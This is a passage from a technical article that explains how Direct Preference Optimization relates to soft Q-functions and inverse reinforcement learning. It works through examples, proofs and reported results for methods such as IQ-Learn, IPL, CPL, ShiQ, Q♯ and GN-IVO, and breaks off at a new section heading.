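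Under this condition, two token rewards are equivalent exactly when their totals differ by the same amount for every response to a given prompt. This is the 2023 paper's definition of equivalence, applied to sums of token rewards. The middle column of the table above meets this definition.

According to a result in the *Primer*, if transitions are deterministic, two rewards with the same soft optimal policy can differ only by potential shaping. Ordinary optimal policies are unchanged by a wider set of reward transformations, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises for a given task. Doubling the reward is one of these transformations, but it does change a soft policy. In the example, with β still 1, doubling aa's reward to ln 16 would raise its optimal probability from 4/7 to 16/19. The soft policy depends on the size of the rewards relative to β, so DPO's log ratios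 have a definite scale.

### Every token reward has a log-ratio form

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper follows from shaping with one particular potential. It states that, for any reference model and any β > 0, every token reward in the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to one of the form

β log π(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s)

for some policy π. Equivalent here means that the optimal policy and the predicted preferences are the same. The theorem also covers Plackett–Luce models, which extend Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

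To prove it, take any reward r, compute V* by the backward pass, and use V* as the potential. This is allowed because V* is zero for finished responses. The shaped reward is r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s), which by the identity equals the scaled log ratio of π*. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It also leaves the preferences unchanged, because it subtracts the same amount, V*(start), from the total reward of every response to the prompt.

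After this shaping, the soft value of every prefix is zero. In the example, ln(0.5 × 10/7 + 0.5 × 4/7) = 0 at the start and ln(0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0 after the prefix a. Klassen notes that the same potential also makes all values zero in the ordinary theory, which would make learning easy. Because the values are zero, choosing a token no longer requires looking ahead. Multiplying each token's reference probability by exp(reward/β) therefore gives the right policy when the reward is the log ratio, although it gave the wrong one when the reward came only at the end.

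*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) had already inverted the soft policy formula in this way for agents that copy an expert. It called the log ratio a "coherent" reward because the copied policy is already optimal for it. Rafailov and colleagues credit that paper with the inversion and add the result about preferences.

The 2024 paper summarises the theorem as saying that DPO can represent any dense reward, meaning one that gives points throughout a response, but this is true only up to equivalence. If labellers awarded a point for a good opening, DPO could learn the right policy and preferences without recovering that point, because a reward given only at the end would have led to the same labels. *RED* (2024), which proposes a way to spread a response's reward over its tokens, similarly observes that every way of spreading it has the same optimal policy as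 DPO. The log ratios show only one of these ways, in which each token receives its soft advantage.

### One reward for each Q-function

Lemma 1 of the same paper states that token rewards and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one to one. The proof takes a few lines.

Given a reward, the backward pass from the ends of the responses produces exactly one Q*. The pass starts at the last token, where Q* equals the reward because a finished response has a value of zero.

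Given Q*, we can compute V*(s′) from the soft Bellman equation for every unfinished prefix and set it to zero for finished responses. Then r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s′). Q* determines both terms on the right, so only one reward is consistent with it. If the terminal value were not fixed, the reward would not be unique, because we could add 3 to the reward for every final token and subtract 3 from the value of every finished response without changing Q*.

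To prove that two different rewards can't share a Q*, Rafailov and colleagues work backward from the end to the first place where the rewards differ. They note that the argument only works if the process can never return to an earlier state. A process with loops may have no last step to start from, and the earlier results they build on use a discount factor instead.

"From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" concludes that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function of some reward. Any model's logits determine one reward, and the model's own policy is optimal for that reward. This is true even of an untrained network, so it does not by itself show that the reward matches human preferences, which has to come from the preference labels.

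The lemma also doesn't make the reward recoverable from the model's behaviour. Suppose two networks generate identical text in the two-token example, but the second has logits 5 higher for both tokens after the prefix a. With β = 1, Lemma 1 gives the second network a reward 5 lower for choosing the first a and 5 higher for whichever token comes next. The networks have the same log ratios because the extra 5 cancels in the softmax. Log ratios are therefore a better score for each token than raw logits.

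### What the credit depends on

A log ratio compares a token's probability with its probability under the reference model, so a different reference gives different credit for the same reward. Suppose the reference model in the example followed a first a with another a 90% of the time instead of 50%. The log ratios for the two tokens of aa would change from 0.357 and 0.470 to 0.454 and 0.078. The second a is still just as necessary for the reward, but it would get little credit because the reference model would almost always write it anyway. Most of the remaining credit would go to the first token, where the outcome is still uncertain.

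*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) objects to using log ratios as token rewards for two reasons. First, the ratios depend heavily on how likely the policy is to generate a token, and a likely token is not necessarily a good one, especially if training has gone poorly. Second, the reference model adds uncertainty and can produce outliers.

Both objections are weak at the optimum. Dividing by the reference probability removes a token's general popularity, so a token to which both models give a probability of 0.99 scores zero. Outliers are also impossible when the reward comes only at the end, because every soft value lies between the lowest and highest reward a response can earn, and no soft advantage can be larger than the gap between them. Both objections are reasonable for a trained network that has not reached π*. If a side effect of training raises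 a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the log ratio is 4.6 even though the token remains rare. The identity still makes this a soft advantage, but for a reward that no labeller intended.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) derives the same log ratio as an estimate of each token's contribution, from the assumption that a response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards. Here too, the estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the DPO training data.

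Li, He and colleagues (2024) use the identity to change the loss in *2D-DPO*. They have GPT-4 score each sentence of a response on five criteria, such as correctness and clarity, and multiply each token's log ratio by its sentence's score. In the final version, they pair the best sentences of the preferred response with the worst of the rejected response and apply a separate Bradley–Terry comparison to each pair.

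This matching departs from the derivation, because two matched sentences usually begin at different prefixes and end before the response is finished, so their soft values do not cancel. Li and colleagues justify the matching by treating β as zero for all other tokens. But as β goes to zero, a token's soft advantage approaches its Q-value minus the highest Q-value at that prefix, which is generally not zero. The method may still be useful in practice, though its measured gains over DPO were small. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, its win rate was 30.3%, compared with 29.4% for DPO, when both started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and 27.0%, compared with 25.9%, when both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reported 95% intervals extend about two points either way.

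## How is the derivation related to inverse soft Q-learning?

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a known reward and computes a Q-function. The token-level derivation of DPO instead starts with the Q-function that a language model's logits represent and works out the corresponding reward. Researchers in robotics and game playing had used this inverse approach for several years, first to copy experts and later to learn from comparisons. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues connected DPO to this work by calling it "a general inverse Q-learning algorithm".

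### Inverting the Bellman equation

Suppose that an action can lead to any of several next states s′, and that a discount factor γ shrinks future rewards. The soft Bellman equation is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where the expectation is over the possible next states. Moving the value to the other side gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

The right-hand side is the inverse soft Bellman operator applied to Q. Since V is a soft maximum of Q, the reward depends only on Q and the state transitions.

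In the two-token example, the first a has a Q-value of 0.916 and leads to a prefix with a soft value of 0.916, so the operator correctly assigns it a reward of 0. If the Q-value of the second a changes from 1.386 to 0 and the other Q-values stay the same, the soft value after the first a drops to 0, and the operator assigns the first a a reward of 0.916. The altered table is still an optimal soft Q-function, but for a different reward. An algorithm can therefore search over Q-functions, compute the reward that each one implies, and check that reward against data. It doesn't need to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, because the softmax of Q is already the best policy for that reward.

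### From known rewards to demonstrations

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the equation that DPO's derivation relies on. With an entropy bonus of strength β, they showed that

V*(s) − γV*(s′) = r(s, a) − β log π*(a|s)

for every action in every state when transitions are deterministic. Conversely, any policy and value function that satisfy this everywhere are optimal. This is the log-ratio identity with a discount and without a reference model. Summed over several steps, it cancels the intermediate values in the same way.

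Nachum and colleagues were given the reward and wanted to find the policy. Their path consistency learning (PCL) algorithm minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the summed equation over stretches of experience. One version uses a single Q network, whose softmax is the policy and whose log-sum-exp is the value. A language model's logits have the same two roles in the DPO derivation.

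The equation holds along any sequence of actions, including poor ones. Ordinary Q-learning has no such multi-step rule, because the value of the best action cannot be calculated from the rewards that follow a bad one. In the two-token example, the equation holds for aa and also for ab, which the optimal policy writes only one time in seven. The DPO derivation can therefore use rejected responses and responses from another model. A 2018 survey, also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a successor called Trust-PCL that replaces the entropy bonus with relative entropy, the kind of penalty DPO uses.

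Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, applied the inverse operator to imitation learning, where the agent has recordings of an expert but no reward. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that favours the expert over every other policy:

max over r, min over π of E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy and ψ is a penalty on the reward. Earlier methods trained a reward and a policy against each other, which is often unstable. Garg and colleagues proved that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one for a fixed policy, so they could search over Q instead of r. The best policy for a given Q is its softmax, which removes the inner minimisation. What remains is to maximise

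E_expert[φ(Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)], with V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

Here s₀ is a starting state, and the function φ contains the penalty. For a squared penalty, φ(x) = x − cx² for some constant c. The left-hand term favors Q-functions that imply high rewards for the expert's actions. The right-hand term ensures that raising every reward by the same amount does not improve the objective.

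Without the penalty, φ(x) is just x, and the values cancel along the expert's trajectories. The objective becomes the average of Q(s, a) − V(s), which is log π(a|s). This is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on the expert's actions. In expectation, IQ-Learn therefore differs from cloning only through its penalty on the implied reward. DPO has no such penalty, and a similar cancellation makes it a supervised loss.

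In their main continuous control test, Garg and colleagues gave each method one expert demonstration on each of five simulated robots and then let it learn by trial and error. The table compares their method's average returns, over several random seeds, with those of the best of three earlier methods.

| Task | Best earlier method | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3312.1 | 3546.4 | 3532.7 |
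| Half-Cheetah | 4080.6 | 5076.6 | 5098.3 |
| Walker | 4107.9 | 5134.0 | 5274.5 |
| Ant | 2299.1 | 4362.9 | 4700.0 |
| Humanoid | 644.5 | 5227.1 | 5312.8 |

With 20 demonstrations per game, IQ-Learn reached expert scores on the Atari game Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. On Hopper, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Expert behaviour alone cannot determine the true reward, because shaping can change the reward without changing the best policy, so the penalty may partly explain the match. Garg and colleagues warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and do not transfer easily to a new environment.

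Rafailov and colleagues credit Garg and colleagues with first exploring the inversion, though Garg and colleagues trace a similar operator to work by Dvijotham and Todorov in 2010 and by Piot, Geist and Pietquin in 2016.

In coherent soft imitation learning, Watson and colleagues first cloned the expert, then used β log [π(a|s)/p(a|s)] as the reward, where π is the clone and p is a prior policy, which can be uniform. If the clone matches an optimal expert, this reward is a shaped version of the true reward. Reinforcement learning with it can then improve the policy. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tune large pretrained policies on harder tasks. DPO's implicit reward has the same formula, but its π comes from preferences instead of demonstrations.

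### From demonstrations to preferences

Preference-based reinforcement learning for robots used to train a reward network on comparisons and then run a standard algorithm on the learned reward. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, removed the reward network. They kept the Bradley–Terry model for two segments of behaviour, but replaced each reward in it with Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]. The loss is

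−log σ( Σ_t r_Q(s_t^w, a_t^w) − Σ_t r_Q(s_t^l, a_t^l) ) + λ × (average of r_Q² over the data),

where r_Q is the reward that Q implies and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm, called IPL, alternates between lowering this loss and refitting a separate value network. It then trains a policy to imitate the actions in the data, giving more weight to those with a high Q(s, a) − V(s).

Adding 1 to every reward does not change the comparison between two segments of equal length, but with γ = 0.99 it raises every Q-value by 100. Without the penalty, nothing in the data stops Q from drifting upwards, and algorithms that improve the policy step by step may never converge.

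Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight datasets with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. Four used simulated walking robots, and four used a robot arm that lifted a cube or moved a can. They ran five random seeds and compared IPL with methods that learn a reward first, all using the same underlying reinforcement learning algorithm. IPL scored higher than Preference Transformer, a reward model with ten times as many parameters, on five of the eight datasets. Counting scores within 5% as ties, they reported that IPL matched or beat a simple reward network, which they had tuned themselves, on six. IPL's average was higher than that network's on only two. On one walking dataset, IPL scored 74.5 and the reward network scored 103.0. IPL's results varied less between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2.

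Removing the penalty gave the clearest result, with IPL's score falling from 73.6 to 10.4 on one walking dataset and from 57.6 to 13.8 on one of the can datasets. For their main results, Hejna and Sadigh used a different estimate of V instead of the soft value, to match earlier work. A version with the soft value did about as well on the four datasets where they reported it.

The IPL paper came out in the same month as the original DPO paper, and its appendix derives DPO as a special case. If a response is a single action with nothing after it, then Q equals r, and writing the Bradley–Terry model in terms of the policy gives the DPO loss. The 2024 derivation instead treats each token as a separate action.

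Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, changed the assumption about labellers. Imagine a robot that gets a reward only on reaching a goal, and two clips in which it fails to get there. In one it moves towards the goal and in the other it moves away. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the usual model predicts a coin flip, although a person would prefer the first. Hejna and colleagues instead assume that labellers compare the sums of the soft advantages. With an entropy bonus, the soft advantage is β log π*(a|s), so the preference probability is

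σ( Σ_t γ^t β log π*(a_t^w|s_t^w) − Σ_t γ^t β log π*(a_t^l|s_t^l) ).

Fitting a policy to this by maximum likelihood requires no Q-function, value or reward network. No values have to cancel, so the segments can start and stop anywhere. The loss of contrastive preference learning (CPL) is exactly the DPO loss if a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, γ is 1, and the segments are complete responses to the same prompt.

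The two assumptions about labellers lead to the same predicted preferences between complete responses to the same prompt, because total reward and total advantage differ only by V*(start). For unfinished text, the predictions differ. In the two-token example, the DPO formula gives a 71% chance that labellers prefer the prefix a to the prefix b. This is correct if labellers compare advantages, but wrong if they compare rewards so far.

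On five of six simulated robot-arm tasks, CPL beat a method that learns a reward and then a policy when both worked from the robot's state. Hejna and colleagues generated the preference labels from estimated advantages, which favours their assumption. Results were mixed on four datasets with real human preferences, where CPL scored 109.1 against 88.6 on one and 48.3 against 71.6 on another.

### What DPO can leave out

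| Method | Data | Discount | Soft value V | Separate policy step | Penalty on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCL | Experience with known rewards | Below 1 in endless processes | Value network, or exact sum from one Q network | No | No, the reward is known |
| IQ-Learn | Expert demonstrations | Below 1 | Exact sum for finite action sets, otherwise an estimate | Only for continuous actions | Yes |
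| IPL | Compared segments and unlabelled experience | Below 1 | Learned estimate | Yes | Yes |
| CPL | Compared segments | Must match the labeller's | Not needed | No | No |
| DPO | Compared complete responses to one prompt | None | Exact sum over the vocabulary | No | No |

Coherent soft imitation learning also starts from demonstrations. It computes its reward without a value function but, unlike DPO, needs a later stage of reinforcement learning.

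Two of DPO's advantages come from the finite vocabulary. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so an algorithm has to estimate the sum inside V. A language model's softmax computes this sum exactly, even if the model's logits are poor. The softmax also produces the policy, so DPO doesn't need a second network to imitate the Q-function.

DPO doesn't need a reward penalty to prevent the upward drift that occurs in IPL, because its probabilities are normalised. Without the penalty, though, when labellers always prefer the same response in a pair, the DPO loss can keep falling as the log ratios grow, never reaching a minimum at a finite ratio. IPL has a unique solution because it includes a squared penalty on the reward.

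### Why a tree of prefixes needs no discount

Rafailov and colleagues point out that IQ-Learn and IPL require γ below 1, whereas RLHF for language models normally has no discount. Hejna and Sadigh's proof shows where the requirement comes from. For a fixed policy, write the rewards and Q-values as vectors and let the matrix P hold the probabilities of going from one state and action to the next. Then

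r = (I − γP)Q.

Each Q gives one r, but each r gives one Q only if the matrix I − γP has an inverse. That inverse is the series I + γP + γ²P² + …, which converges whenever γ is below 1.

Without a discount, the series may not converge. For example, if a state's only action leads back to the same state with a reward of 1, then Q is 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 1, the equation is Q = r + Q, which has no solution if r is nonzero and is solved by every number if r is 0.

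A prefix cannot repeat within a response, so if no response has more than T tokens, P^T = 0 and the series ends after T terms, even with γ = 1. The Q-value of a token is then its reward plus the expected rewards of the tokens after it. For the optimal soft Q-function, the policy depends on Q, but computing Q backward from the ends of the responses still gives a unique answer.

Rafailov and colleagues remark that their proof of Lemma 1, the one-to-one correspondence, does not hold in general decision processes. This is consistent with IQ-Learn's result for processes with loops, because the proof of Lemma 1 starts from the last token, while IQ-Learn's proof uses the discount. Either a discount or a tree of bounded depth is enough for the correspondence, which can fail when a process has neither. Never returning to an earlier state is not quite sufficient, since a response that never ended would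 have no last token to start from, but in practice developers cap the length.

Having no discount also helps the values cancel. Suppose labellers add up rewards without a discount but the Bellman equation uses γ = 0.99. Then 1% of the soft value of every unfinished prefix stays in the total. For a 100-token response whose prefixes all have a soft value of 0.5, the leftover is about 0.5. That could shift a 50% preference to 62%, and the loss would need a value estimate to correct for it.

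### Is DPO really inverse Q-learning?

The word "inverse" fits because DPO infers a reward from human judgements, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. The DPO loss also results from substituting Q-values for rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, as IPL does, and applying the model to complete responses to one prompt, without a discount or a penalty.

The term "Q-learning" fits DPO less well. Q-learning moves the Q-value of an action towards its reward plus the value of the next state, so information about later rewards reaches earlier steps one step at a time. DPO makes no such update, and its loss never compares the values of successive prefixes. The Bellman equation holds for a DPO model because the implied reward is defined to make it hold, and the same is true of an untrained network. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that DPO does not train a policy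 to maximise reward and that they do not expect its implied Q-values to rise steadily during training, as those of a reinforcement learning algorithm might.

They also argue that earlier methods needed an additional reinforcement learning loop, which DPO avoids. This is true of IPL, which keeps refitting its value network, and of coherent soft imitation learning. It is less clearly true of IQ-Learn with discrete actions, which maximises a single concave function of Q. CPL had avoided the loop six months earlier.

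CPL is the method most similar to DPO. Both losses depend only on soft advantages, so "advantage fitting" would describe DPO more accurately than "Q-function learning". The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the logits as Q-values. IQ-Learn and IPL penalise the implied reward, which depends on V, so their training data influence the relative values of states. The DPO loss has no term that does this.

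## Does training with DPO actually learn a Q-function?

Any language model is an optimal soft Q-function for some reward, so DPO training can only change which reward that is. The claim that DPO learns a Q-function therefore depends on whether the trained model's implied reward matches the labellers' judgements.

### What holds for any model

Take any model π that gives every token a positive probability, as a softmax always does, and a reference model with the same property. Define the reward of each token as

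r(s, a) = β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)].

Now work backward from the end of the response. At the last token, Q* equals r, so the soft value is

V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) = β log Σ_a π(a|s) = β log 1 = 0.

One token earlier, the next value is zero, so Q* = r and the same calculation again gives V* = 0. This repeats back to the prompt, so the optimal policy at every prefix is π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β), which equals π(a|s).

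This proof doesn't use preferences. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 90% of the time and "Canberra" 10% of the time, while the reference model's probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. With β = 1, the implied reward is 0.811 for "Sydney" and −1.792 for "Canberra". The model's average reward is 0.551 and its KL penalty is also 0.551, so its score is 0, the highest any policy can get under this reward. Likewise, if the preferred and rejected responses were swapped in every training pair, DPO would still produce an optimal soft Q-function, but for a reward that favors the responses people rejected.

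Rafailov and colleagues note that the implied reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". They then ask how to fine-tune the model so that its reward agrees with human preferences, which requires data. Some later work treats the Q-function reading as a guarantee about training. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, write that as the learned advantage approaches A*, the policy "inevitably approaches" π*. This is true, but the learned advantage is just the policy's scaled log ratio, so each reaches its target exactly when the other does. Whether training gets them there depends on the preference comparisons.

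### When the DPO minimiser is the optimal policy

Suppose that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with some reward r(x, y). For one pair of responses, let p be the probability that they prefer y₁ to y₂, and let h be the model's scaled log ratio for y₁ minus its scaled log ratio for y₂. The expected loss on this pair is

−p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h).

The derivative of the expected loss on a pair with respect to h is σ(h) − p, so the loss has a single minimum where σ(h) = p, which means h = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The optimal policy π* satisfies this for every pair, so it minimises the whole loss. Any other minimiser must have the same h as π* on every pair in the data.

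If a chain of compared pairs connects every pair of responses to the prompt, adding the differences along the chains shows that each response's scaled log ratio equals its reward plus a constant. Since the probabilities add up to one, the constant must be −β log Z(x), and the minimiser is π*. A distribution over complete responses also determines the probability of every next token, so each token's scaled log ratio is then the optimal soft advantage for the reward that models human preferences, and the Q-function interpretation applies to that reward.

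The two-token example shows what happens when some comparisons are missing. The reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25, β is 1, and the reward is ln 4 for aa and 0 for the others. Labellers therefore prefer aa to any other response 80% of the time.

| Pairs that labellers compare | Policies that minimise the loss |
|---|---|
| aa with ab | Any policy that follows a first a with another a 80% of the time |
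| Also aa with ba | aa: 4x, ab: x, ba: x, bb: 1 − 6x, for any x between 0 and 1/6 |
| Also aa with bb | Only the optimal policy, with x = 1/7 |

In the top row, both responses begin with a, so the log ratio of the first token appears in both sums and cancels. The loss therefore does not depend on how often the model begins with a. If the model has a separate adjustable probability at each prefix and starts as a copy of the reference, gradient descent never changes its first-token probabilities. The model ends up as the policy that reweights by immediate reward only, which scored 0.458 against the optimum of 0.560.

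Real datasets are much closer to the top row than the bottom. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) sampled five responses to each prompt and kept only the highest- and lowest-ranked, leaving one pair per prompt. If both responses have 200 tokens, that pair constrains only the difference between two sums of 200 log ratios. Anything else the network learns about those log ratios comes from other prompts. A network that shares its weights across prompts may well generalise correctly, but the proof above doesn't cover that.

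DPO can also learn the wrong policy when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Clavier and colleagues tested it on a problem with three choices, whose rewards were 2.5, 2 and 1, and a uniform reference policy. Their simulated labellers always preferred the better choice, and DPO converged to the wrong policy. With β = 1, the optimal policy would make the three choices about 55%, 33% and 12% of the time. DPO cannot recover these shares because such labels show the order of the choices but not how far apart their rewards are. Two other methods found the correct policy, but they received the rewards directly.

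We can't tell even from perfect preference data when in a response the reward arrives, because Bradley–Terry uses only total rewards. If one reader deducts 2 points on reaching a false salary figure in a summary, and another deducts them at the end, their labels lead to the same DPO minimiser. Its log ratios place the deduction at the false figure, because the first reader's reward drops there and the second reader's soft value drops there in view of the later deduction.

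### Does the credit land on the right tokens?

If DPO has learned a useful soft advantage, a factual error should therefore lower the log ratio at the token where it occurs, even though labellers only judged whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 at an interview and had just been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job.

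The researchers copied a correct summary of the post, changing the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". They then coloured each token in both versions by its implicit reward, using the SFT model as the reference. Both errors stood out, while the other tokens had similar values in the two versions.

The second error is more interesting because the summary is already wrong once it contains "250k". A model that tracked only the overall quality of the text might treat everything after that point as bad. A soft advantage compares each token with the alternatives at the same prefix, so ordinary words after the mistake should keep normal values and "management" should still stand out. The researchers report this pattern and call it a promising sign of "stitching", the ability to combine lessons from different training examples.

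Their appendix adds two more posts. In a summary of a post about returning to running, the colouring marked an invented "busted knee", and in one about video cameras, it marked "iPhone". In all three cases the total implicit reward was also higher for the correct summary.

This is weak evidence. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, and the errors were large and directly contradicted the post. They did not measure how often the colouring finds an error or wrongly marks a correct word. They describe the results as qualitative and call for a larger study. They also cite DPO models' good performance as classifiers on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but RewardBench tests how models rank whole responses. A model can rank responses correctly while assigning credit to the wrong tokens.

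Later checks are less encouraging, though none of them settles the question:

- *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) coloured one response pair in the same way. Its analysis found nearly uniform rewards across the tokens, although DPO did give lower rewards to several wrong tokens, such as an incorrect "13". One pair is no better a sample than three.

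- Zhao and colleagues tracked the size of each token's implicit reward throughout a DPO run. The 20% of tokens with the largest values early in training overlapped only partly with the 20% at the end, and the ranking settled gradually. They also measured how much each token's reward varied over the latter half of training. It varied more where the reference model was less certain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

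*Se-DPO* measures stability rather than accuracy, but its results matter to anyone inferring token-level credit from a single checkpoint. Other researchers had found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these came from early training rather than a permanent flaw. A direct test of accuracy would compare the log ratios with errors people marked in many responses.

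### ShiQ

DPO never trains the soft values of prefixes, but several other methods do. One is ShiQ, which Clavier and colleagues designed to make a language model's logits satisfy the soft Bellman equation. It learns from single responses with known rewards instead of preference pairs.

Let v(s) be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at prefix s, and let v_ref(s) be the same quantity for the reference model. For an outcome-only reward R(x, y), the ShiQ loss adds up the following over every position t in a response:

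( R(x, y) − β log [π(rest of y | s_t)/π_ref(rest of y | s_t)] − β [v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] )².

By the identity from the DPO derivation, the total reward from a prefix onward equals its soft value plus the scaled log ratios of the remaining tokens. The square is therefore zero when β[v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] equals V*(s_t). In the two-token example, this difference must be 0.916 after the prefix a, but the DPO loss does not constrain it.

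Because the loss subtracts v_ref, a model that starts as a copy of the reference has zero loss if the reward is zero. Without this subtraction, training would begin by correcting arbitrary offsets in the logits, which could push the policy away from the reference for no benefit. Using all the remaining tokens of the response in the loss speeds up learning, because with an ordinary one-step Bellman loss, the final reward would need about 200 updates to reach the first token of a 200-token response.

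Clavier and colleagues prove that the minimiser gives π* if the dataset covers every response that the reference model could generate. No real dataset does, so ShiQ also relies on generalisation. However, each scored response constrains the value of all its prefixes, whereas a DPO pair constrains only a single difference between its two responses.

In a test on a 5×5 grid, an agent could earn 4 points at an intermediate cell and 3 at the goal. Only ShiQ consistently found both rewards. DPO, trained on pairs that each contained a path from the optimal policy and a random path, reached the goal but missed the intermediate reward. When the only reward was 7 points at the goal, all methods succeeded. The comparison favours ShiQ because it received the reward at each step. DPO's preference labels also depended on which policy had produced each path, so they did not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

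On Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless responses, ShiQ did about as well as a method that trains on pairs with known rewards, while DPO reached a narrower range of rewards. ShiQ outperformed a multi-turn version of DPO on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which models call functions over several turns. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and, for the single-turn tests, scored its answers to 128 validation prompts with a reward model.

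### Q♯

Bellman updates correct one value estimate with another, a practice known as bootstrapping that can be unstable in large networks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, avoid it with the formula for V* as an average over the reference model's completions. For an outcome-only reward, the same formula applies to a token:

Q*(s, a) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | s, a].

If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the Q-value of a token a depends only on β and the probability p that the reference model reaches a correct answer after choosing a. Q♯ trains a small network to estimate this probability as p̂, using the standard loss for a yes-or-no outcome, −R log p̂ − (1 − R) log(1 − p̂). The reference model never changes. During generation, Q♯ multiplies the reference probability of each token by 1 − p̂ + p̂ exp(1/β) and renormalises. With β = 0.1, the value that Zhou and colleagues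 used, a token with a 1% chance of success gets a factor of 221, and a token with no chance gets a factor of 1.

For each training response, the guided model writes the beginning, and the reference model takes over at a random point and finishes it. The network therefore trains on the kind of prefixes it will be given in use, and the completions still follow the reference model, as the formula requires.

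An earlier method, controlled decoding, guides the reference model by its average reward. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which this fails. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and another gives a reward of 1 in 5% of the reference model's attempts and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so controlled decoding chooses the first branch as β shrinks. The soft values at β = 0.1 are 0.1 and 0.70, which favor the second branch.

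The table shows their results on two sets of maths problems, with a 1-billion-parameter value network guiding an 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Reference model | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| MATH accuracy, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

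The gains in accuracy over controlled decoding are small, and the main benefit of the soft value is that Q♯ stays closer to the reference model.

Zhou and colleagues also compared Q♯ with DPO on a planning task. The model sees a graph in which d paths lead out from a centre, and it must write the path to a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches it to guess the first node, which is right 1/d of the time. Q♯ reached nearly perfect accuracy on new graphs, while DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected paths and ended with an accuracy of 0. DPO training therefore ended far from the optimal policy on this task, whatever policy minimises its loss. Controlled decoding did about as well as Q♯, so the advantage came from training a separate value network, not from the soft value in particular.

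### GN-IVO

Learning values need not require a value network. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, start from a result that also follows from the DPO derivation. Under an outcome-only reward, adding up the optimal policy's scaled log ratios from the prompt to a prefix s gives

β log [π*(prefix)/π_ref(prefix)] = V*(s) − V*(start).

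In the two-token example, the optimal policy's first-step probability is 10/7 times the reference's for a and 4/7 times for b. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 0.916, which is V*(a) − V*(b). We can therefore compare how promising two prefixes are using the probability of each whole prefix relative to the reference, but not using the log ratio of a single token.

Their method, GN-IVO, samples K responses to a prompt from the current model and cuts them all off at the same random position. Let ρ_i be the new model's probability for prefix i divided by the old model's. The loss is

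−Σ_i w_i log (ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j),

where the weight w_i is exp(R_i/β) divided by the sum of these exponentials over the group. A prefix gets a high weight when the response it came from ended well. One completion may have been lucky, but exp(R/β) averaged over all completions of a prefix equals exp(V*/β). Choi and colleagues prove that, with exact exponential weights and unlimited data, the minimiser recovers the soft value up to a constant that is the same for all prefixes of the same prompt and length.

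After each round, the updated model becomes the new reference. If every round reached its optimum, n rounds would produce the same model as one round with a penalty of β/n instead of the stated β.

On the AMC 2023 maths competition, GN-IVO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 27.5% to 42.5%. The next best methods, GRPO and RLOO, reached 35.0%, and a version of DPO that samples new pairs during training reached 22.5%. Each problem counts for 2.5 percentage points, so GN-IVO's lead over GRPO is three problems.

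Comparing GN-IVO with a one-step version that scores only complete responses is more informative about prefixes. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the full method earned an average reward of 3.370 on a helpfulness task, compared with 2.562 for the one-step version. On summaries, where responses are short, the full method scored 3.347 and the one-step version scored 3.398. Each score is the best of three training runs.

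### Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization

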